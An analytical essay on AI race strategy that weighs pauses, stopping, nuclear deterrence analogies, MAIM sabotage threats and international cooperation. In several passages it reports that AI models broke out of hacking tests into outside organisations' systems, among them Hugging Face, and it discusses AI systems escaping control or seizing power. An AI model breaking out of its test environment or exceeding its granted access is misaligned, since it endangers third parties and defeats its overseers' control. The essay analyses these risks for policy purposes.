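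### A pause with a way back

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of stopping alone. Irving defends a plan in which one leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments too. The company moves its researchers to alignment and to improving existing products so that it doesn't lose them. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

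This pause is unilateral because the company starts without waiting for anyone, and conditional because it ends if others don't follow. Most of Alexander's objection doesn't apply, since the careful company keeps its staff and can return to the race. The main drawback is that the company could lose part of its lead during the pause.

Irving argues that persuading a company to pause only if its rivals agree to pause too would be no easier than persuading it to pause alone. With a conditional pause, the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and work out a shared definition with others later.

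The company faces the same difficulty at the end of Irving's pause, because it must decide whether its rivals have followed. They may slow down a little, or only claim to have done so. A company that is losing money will be tempted to conclude that they haven't followed. It could reduce that temptation by announcing in advance how long it will wait and what would count as following, and by letting outside evaluators judge.

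Lifland proposes something similar for a country. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

### If everyone reasoned this way

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a moral test he learned partly from Alexander's own essays. Alexander once distinguished tactics that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, from tactics that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing to build powerful AI is a tactic of the second kind.

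Buterin accepts that Plan C makes perfect sense from the point of view of the people carrying it out. But other groups also believe they are the good ones and that the world will be safer if they get there first. He compares Plan C with a technology entrepreneur's much cruder call for American dominance. Alexander's version sounds wise and reluctant, but Buterin thinks the two plans are the same in substance.

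One reply, in the spirit of David Lyons, is that the test describes the plan too broadly. If only companies that really were more careful than their rivals raced, there would be few racers, and the result might be good. But no company can follow that rule directly, because it can only act on whether it *believes* it is more careful, and nearly every company believes this. If they all race, the result is the race we have now.

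Alexander replied to Buterin within days, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander's first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he denies that people who have tried hard to reach a deal and failed should then press the better side to surrender. He supports this with comparisons to war and nuclear disarmament, and Pace disputes those comparisons.

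This is a good answer to anyone who demands that careful companies stop no matter what. It is a weaker defence of what the companies have done so far, because it applies only to those that have tried their hardest. Companies that spent years widening their lead before proposing a slowdown have not obviously met that condition. Buterin's test therefore supports making a serious, early offer to stop together more clearly than it supports stopping alone.

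### What counts as a good outcome

In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, criticises the values of some people who make these decisions. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

Suppose people at a company think that a future in which happy AIs replace humanity is 90 percent as good as one in which humanity survives. In their view, a project with a 20 percent chance of ending that way would reduce the future's expected value by only 2 percent (0.20 × 0.10), so fairly modest benefits could justify it. Almost everyone else would count the same outcome as a total loss.

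Hendrycks's objection is a reason not to let a company's staff decide privately what counts as lowering the risk, because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build if one of them cares little whether humans or AIs inherit the world. The objection doesn't refute the argument in Amodei's essays, which appeal to human health, prosperity and freedom. A utilitarian could also reject the trade, since the AIs might not be happy, or even conscious.

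### Staying, stopping and pausing, in numbers

A comment on StanislavKrym's post gives a simple version of the case for Anthropic continuing to build frontier AI. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops advanced AI first, but only 60 percent when anyone else does, stopping unilaterally is a bad bet. This leaves out Anthropic's effect on how fast everyone moves, which the comparison below includes. All the numbers are illustrative.

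In a hypothetical race, the risk of disaster is 20 percent if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 40 percent if a rival does. If the careful company stays in the race, it and a rival are equally likely to be first, so the total risk is 30 percent. If it stops, a rival will certainly be first, but without the company's competition the rivals will take *m* months longer. Each extra month gives the world time to prepare and lowers the risk by one percentage point, so the total risk is 40 − *m* percent.

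If the company pauses conditionally, there is a 20 percent chance that the others follow, which would lower the risk to 15 percent. If they don't, the company resumes from further behind, with only a 30 percent chance of being first, so the risk is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 34 percent. The failed pause still recovers a quarter of the *m* months, which lowers the risk to 34 − *m*/4 percent. The overall risk if the company pauses is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × (34 − *m*/4) = 30.2 − 0.2*m* percent.

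| Months by which the company speeds up rivals | Stay | Stop | Pause conditionally | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% | 30.2% | Stay |
| 6 | 30% | 34% | 29.0% | Pause |
| 12 | 30% | 28% | 27.8% | Pause |
| 18 | 30% | 22% | 26.6% | Stop |

Staying is best if the company speeds its rivals up by less than one month. A conditional pause is best between one month and a little over twelve, and stopping is best beyond that. Without the option of a conditional pause, the company should stay if it speeds its rivals up by less than ten months and stop if it speeds them up by more.

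If there is no chance that others will follow, pausing is never the best option. With no speed-up, pausing beats staying only if the others are more than 21 percent likely to follow, and with a six-month speed-up that threshold falls to about 14 percent. The approval of rival chief executives is therefore relevant even if they don't mean all of it.

How careful the company is also matters. If the risk when the company comes first is 30 percent instead of 20, staying carries a total risk of 35 percent. Pausing is then better than staying even if the company doesn't speed anyone up, and stopping becomes the best choice at a little over nine months. A company that is no more careful than its rivals loses its reason for staying.

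No one knows the real values. American companies are so close to one another that one of them leaving now probably could not delay the others for long, which favours staying or pausing over stopping for good. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk favours pausing or stopping, because it implies that each extra month matters a good deal. Every option in the table is frightening, so even if a 30 percent chance of disaster is the best a company can do alone, it would have reason to look for better options.

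### How the companies have behaved

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also holds back at times. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. It also slowed its broader development and paused work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight.

OpenAI's pause could support either side. If OpenAI became more cautious because Anthropic set an example, the Race to the Top works. If it would have been cautious anyway, the rival that would take Anthropic's place is less dangerous than the argument assumes, and Anthropic has less reason to be at the frontier. The pause is also weaker evidence of caution than an earlier one would have been, because it came only after OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

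Soon after OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, after a configuration error gave them access to the internet, according to Nairametrics. Amodei calls such incidents at other companies less severe than OpenAI's, but Anthropic's make it harder to assume that the two developers differ widely in safety.

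When Musk backed Amodei's call in September, he said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from criminals who might misuse a model, but it would do much less about a model that escapes during a test, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

According to Yeniçağ, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable but admit their fears in private. People who share those fears still disagree about what to do. Stanciuc contrasts Coxon, who decided that the case for racing wasn't good enough to justify staying on, with Hubinger, who decided that it was.

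Such fears do not prove that disaster is coming, and Hubinger's willingness to voice his in public may be a sign of a healthy company. But the case for a careful developer depends on its ability to recognise danger and act on it. If many of its employees came to think the danger had arrived, the company should stop or at least explain publicly why it disagreed.

### What companies, employees and governments owe

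Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This commitment is valuable but weak, because a company might never become certain that safety is impossible and could keep building for years without knowing how to achieve it. A better condition would be to stop unless there is good evidence that the next model is safe enough to train. Anthropic took a small step in that direction when it delayed training by six weeks to meet a higher standard of alignment and security.

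A company that justifies itself by its rivals' behaviour should also do what it can to change that behaviour. It should offer to stop if they do, and state its terms. OpenAI goes further in its charter, promising that if a safety-minded project comes close to building human-level AI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. If companies believe their own arguments about carefulness, some should be willing to discuss joining the most careful one. Each company seems to think the others should join it, which is a bad sign.

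Employees are in a different position because someone else can usually fill their job, as in the case of George the chemist. People with rare skills are harder to replace, and the effect of leaving also depends on the role. A company that loses a pretraining researcher such as Coxon loses someone who was making its models more capable, whereas losing an alignment researcher may make it less safe without slowing it down. So SURA's demand that everyone quit regardless of role is hard to defend, even for someone who thinks the race is wrong.

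Resigning can also influence other people. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz credits Coxon and the Hugging Face incident, among other events, with alarming staff at the companies and alerting the public and Washington. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. But not every resignation will reach 100 million people. The tenth is likely to get less attention than the first, and the company still loses another person who might have objected from inside. Those who stay have a duty to use their position, for example by refusing work they think is reckless and telling outside evaluators what they know.

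Governments have the least excuse for treating the race as inevitable. A company can truthfully say that it cannot stop its competitors, but the American government can require every company in the country to slow down, change competition law so that companies may agree to slow down together, and negotiate with China. If it refuses because AI is coming anyway, it helps make that true. It cannot stop China by itself, so it has some reason not to give up its lead permanently before finding out what China would accept. But that is a reason to negotiate, and Lifland's proposal to pause first and resume only if talks fail would let it negotiate while taking the danger seriously.

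## How far nuclear deterrence is a guide to AI development

Supporters and critics of building frontier AI both borrow from the nuclear debate. Scott Alexander argues that a careful company stopping on its own would be like a country disarming while its enemies stay armed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares its plan to stop any state from racing to superintelligence with mutual assured destruction. Kavka's four conditions can help check how closely AI development resembles nuclear deterrence, though he wrote them for nuclear weapons and applying them to AI extends his argument.

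### Kavka's conditions applied to AI

Kavka's definition of a special deterrent situation requires the agent to believe "reasonably and correctly" that the conditions hold. A company might reasonably believe that it must build powerful AI to protect people and still be wrong, in which case Kavka's argument would not cover it.

The moral problem of nuclear deterrence arises when an agent probably has to intend harm to innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. Anthropic and its competitors intend no such harm. A state might, if it planned to answer an attack by using AI to shut down the enemy's hospitals and water supply. That plan would face the same objections as a threat to bomb cities. For a company, the closest equivalent is having to build something that endangers innocent people.

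It is also unclear what would count as the offence in AI development. An authoritarian government that used AI to dominate other countries would be doing something much like the attack that Nation N fears. A careless company that lost control of its AI would not be attacking anyone. Its recklessness would still wrong the people the AI killed, but a careful company also risks losing control. Unless the careful company is much more careful than its rival, it can't easily claim to be defending against an offence.

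Kavka also requires that the intention be very likely to prevent the offence. A threat of retaliation gives an enemy a reason not to attack. A company that builds powerful AI gives its rivals no reason to hold back, and may make them hurry, as in a security dilemma. The company can protect people only by getting so far ahead that its rivals' systems no longer matter, or by developing safety methods that its rivals adopt. Alexander estimates that a really good version of Plan C would succeed at least nine times in ten, which would meet Kavka's condition, but that estimate is for the best case.

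The harms must be very large, and the probabilities must substantially favour having the intention. AI easily meets the first condition. Kavka counts the stakes as high enough if the possible outcomes differ enormously, even when nobody can calculate expected values. But he then tells the agent to do whatever utilitarian considerations favour, which may be impossible to determine without reliable probabilities. Humanity might die out because a careful company built superintelligence, or because it left the job to someone worse. In the invented race described earlier, the best choice changed from staying to pausing to stopping as a single unknown number rose, so the calculation doesn't clearly favour building.

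Finally, the agent must have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the intention if the offence happens anyway. AI differs most from N's case here, because N never has to act on its intention if deterrence works. Under Plan C, as Buterin summarises it, the careful companies release their superintelligence just before the others catch up, so they do the dangerous thing if the plan goes well. They can't say, as N's leaders can, that they hope never to act on their intention. They would say that releasing it will be right because it will be safe by then. If that is true, they intend nothing wrong and don't need Kavka's argument, but if it is false, carrying out the plan is itself the disaster.

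In one respect, an absolutist has less reason to object to an AI company than to N. Kavka's premise allows only a small risk of doing evil on purpose, whereas losing control of an AI system would be an accident, however terrible. But a company that deters nobody is not in a special deterrent situation, though a state that built AI weapons for reprisals might be, if it could show that bluffing would fail and that the probabilities favoured the threat.

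### Differences between a bomb and an AI system

Nuclear weapons can protect a country for decades without being launched, whereas AI is useful only when it is running. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that AI is a general-purpose technology, and adds that it is more like electricity than nuclear weapons. Lonergan doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows that a developer can't make AI safe by promising never to use it. Companies also earn money when people use their models, so competition pushes them towards wider use.

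That weakens the case for building, but the same difference also strengthens it, because an AI model can protect people without frightening anyone, for example by repairing software or helping to design a vaccine. Lackey objected to deterrence on behalf of people in neutral countries. They have had no more say in the development of AI than in deterrence, but they might at least get some of its benefits.

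A nuclear bomb has no aims of its own, so guards and locks do much to keep it safe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that superintelligence would not be a mere tool and might not stay under its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that even much less capable models can get past the barriers around them. This weakens the case for building dangerous AI capabilities for defence.

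A more hopeful but speculative possibility is that an AI system with reliably good aims would refuse a later government's order to commit a massacre, which a missile can't do. That would reduce the risk of misuse by a later government, which was one of the largest risks of developing a nuclear weapon. But developers don't yet know how to give a very capable system reliably good aims, and a government that controlled the system might retrain it.

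If a developer lost control of a superintelligent system, it could be among the victims. Nuclear war would also hurt the country that started it, through retaliation and perhaps failed harvests, but a country isn't harmed by a deterrent it never uses. The danger to the builder weakens a government's selfish reason to race, because winning might not make the country safe. It should also make agreement easier, since each side has a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on trusting the other. But the danger may not make developers careful enough to race safely. In the mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut precautions even though none of them would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

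A lead in AI also protects a state much less dependably than a nuclear arsenal does. A state with a few submarines at sea can retaliate after losing everything else, even if its enemy has ten times as many warheads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first in AI would give a state comparable security. They suggest that a developer at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one that was only slightly behind. A rival could also steal the model or attack the data centre. And because AI keeps improving, a state can never have enough AI capability in the way that it can have enough warheads.

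This mostly weakens the case for building, but it makes falling far behind more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of AI finding an enemy's submarines and missiles so that a first strike could destroy them. But Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help armed forces deceive each other, which would keep such weapons hidden. If the danger is real, it gives a state a good reason to keep up with its rivals, but not necessarily to lead them.

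### Alexander's analogies and Pace's replies

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander offers four comparisons, which Pace quotes in full, and admits that none is perfect. He thinks both main American parties lie constantly but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good arms makers to stop supplying it. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't want a country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

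Pace offers four comparisons in return. Pace doesn't match them to Alexander's one by one, but they form natural pairs.

Pace's story about Mexico contrasts with the case of arming Ukraine. Drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. The two cases differ morally in who bears the harm. Ukraine fights the army that invaded it, while the militia attacks a government that has done it no wrong. A company building superintelligence endangers everyone, not only its reckless rivals, so Pace's comparison is closer on this point.

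In Pace's nuclear example, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone, because the smoke would make all crops fail. Goodistan already has all the weapons it wants. Badistan is secretly building enough to seize power by threatening extinction, and Thirdistan is racing to do the same first so that it can disarm Badistan. The country in Alexander's example keeps its weapons to preserve a balance, whereas Thirdistan creates a new danger to gain power. So the two sides disagree about whether a careful AI company is preserving a balance or creating a new danger.

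Both descriptions are partly true. The companies already have powerful models, but Plan C requires a far more powerful one that doesn't exist yet. Keeping today's models and not training stronger ones would be more like keeping an existing arsenal, and Alexander's analogy is not an argument against that.

Pace replaces the example of Twitter with TwitBook, an imaginary social network so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor called FaceSpace, intending to make it safer once everyone has joined. The two cases differ in how much each person contributes to the harm. Someone who stays on Twitter is one more user of a service that would exist anyway, while the founders of FaceSpace make a second deadly product. A researcher who makes frontier models more capable is closer to the founders, though an alignment researcher might not be.

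The remaining pair contrasts voting for the lesser evil with a safety company that decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. A voter chooses between candidates whom other people have put forward, one of whom will win regardless, whereas the safety company adds another option. The disagreement is about whether the person choosing between evils was forced to choose. Nobody forces a company to enter the race, although an employee deciding today whether to leave may be in a position more like that of Alexander's voter.

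Pace also changes who is making the decision. In the stories about Mexico and Goodistan, "you" are a government that has already stopped the worse side and could stop the other too. Alexander has in mind people who can't stop the worse side. He would presumably agree that a government able to halt every company should do so, because a mutual pause is his first choice. Pace's examples therefore apply better to the US government than to an employee of Anthropic.

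The comparisons with surrender and disarmament also make stopping look final. A country that has surrendered usually can't resume the war if its enemy behaves badly, but the company in Irving's plan resumes training if nobody else pauses.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from trying to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threatened measures range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres.

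Hendrycks and Khoja explain how states might make such threats stable. Governments would discuss which developments alarmed them, respond to these in gradually stronger steps, and work towards inspections. The clearest reason for sabotage would be fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. This could quickly give one state an overwhelming lead, or leave nobody in control. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can carry out the threat because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

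Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stress that it relies on pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, while nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. MAIM is largely defence by denial, a term also used for vaccines and missile defences. The distinction matters morally because nuclear retaliation comes too late to save anyone, whereas sabotage can still prevent the harm. If it would be right to disable an empty data centre to stop a project that might kill everyone, then even the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which forbids intending to do what would be wrong, allows a state to intend to do so.

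MAIM also offers a way out of the logical conflict between a duty to deter and a ban on building, which arises only if deterring requires building. If a state can stop a rival's superintelligence by sabotage, it can fulfil its duty to deter without building one itself.

This escape is only partial, because the state still needs other dangerous capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to use many AI systems to fix their own security flaws, which might eventually keep out even the best government hackers. A state might then need AI almost as advanced as its rival's to break in, though this is an inference, not their claim. Without such AI, it would have to rely on missiles. Firing a missile at another nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war, perhaps over a mistaken belief that the building held a dangerous project.

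Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja report. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose if it were sabotaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping is worth nothing to a state, superintelligence is worth 100, and sabotage would waste equipment worth 10. If the state has a 20 percent chance of escaping sabotage, continuing has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, so it continues. The threat deters it only if its chance of escape is below about 9 percent.

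Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still slow such a state down, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. That is a fair answer, because denial can work even when deterrence fails. But states would then be attacking each other's data centres rather than just threatening to, and the risk of war would be much greater.

The RAND researchers also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their reply is convincing when a state openly seeks dominance, but less so when it says it wants cures for diseases and nobody can verify its purpose, a difficulty that germ laboratories also raise.

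It is also hard to know when to act. Lonergan thinks it is harder to deter states from developing advanced AI than from using it in particular ways, partly because governments lack reliable signs that a rival is close to a critical threshold. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that threats can work without a precise line. For example, nobody has specified how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested the limit.

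The threat of sabotage would apply to careful developers too. China has no more reason to trust an American company's superintelligence than the United States has to trust a Chinese one. Under Plan C, careful companies would widen their lead and then build superintelligence, which is the kind of project that rivals would sabotage under MAIM. A government that accepted MAIM would therefore have to accept limits on its own companies, however careful they were.

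### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't in a state's own interest, even if the state is likely to win. They define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, and AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems with the wrong aims might seize power, people might misuse systems that obey them, or a frightened state might start a preventive war. A series of disruptions might also make society collapse, or people might gradually hand over control to AI. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of AI with the wrong aims. Preventing the others depends heavily on laws, institutions and treaties, which take time to establish.

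Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to detect when a model is dangerous, which achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by revising a simple game between two states. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes for each state, with higher numbers being better.

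| Value to a state | Neither races | Only it races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view that favours racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the added risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top two rows, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that this is no longer so in the third row. That is true, but only just, because racing is still better if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back. Their argument therefore depends on cooperation having large benefits. With the figures in the last row, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is more than one-third.

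They also point out that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, each state could be worse off when both race than when it holds back and loses. Changing the last figure from 1 to −1, for example, would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. But this is plausible only if a second racer adds a great deal to the danger.

The table also leaves out the effect of one state's choice on the other's. If a state races, its rival may conclude that it has to race as well. The argument "We are better off racing whatever they do" therefore has the same flaw as the dominance argument for disarmament. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun, citing modest government investment and the free movement of researchers between companies. That is harder to believe in late 2026, when the American president says "whoever wins AI wins".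 Their point about provocation still applies, since a state can speed up a race that has already begun.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about MAIM because it could give time for safety research and negotiation, but it also risks escalation and might encourage states to build AI systems that seek power over their enemies. They expect it to be temporary, since better chips and methods will eventually let developers advance without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope only to gain some years to establish something more stable.

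Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident about cooperation, which they call "robustly promising". States could agree on safety tests or a halt, verify that others comply, and punish those that don't. Unlike MAIM, this would probably not increase the risk of war. But they don't estimate how likely states are to agree, and inspections would face the same problem as MAIM if dangerous work no longer needed large data centres.

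In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After a November meeting, the US government said that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. These steps fall far short of the agreements that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing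 that it had not ordered an attack.
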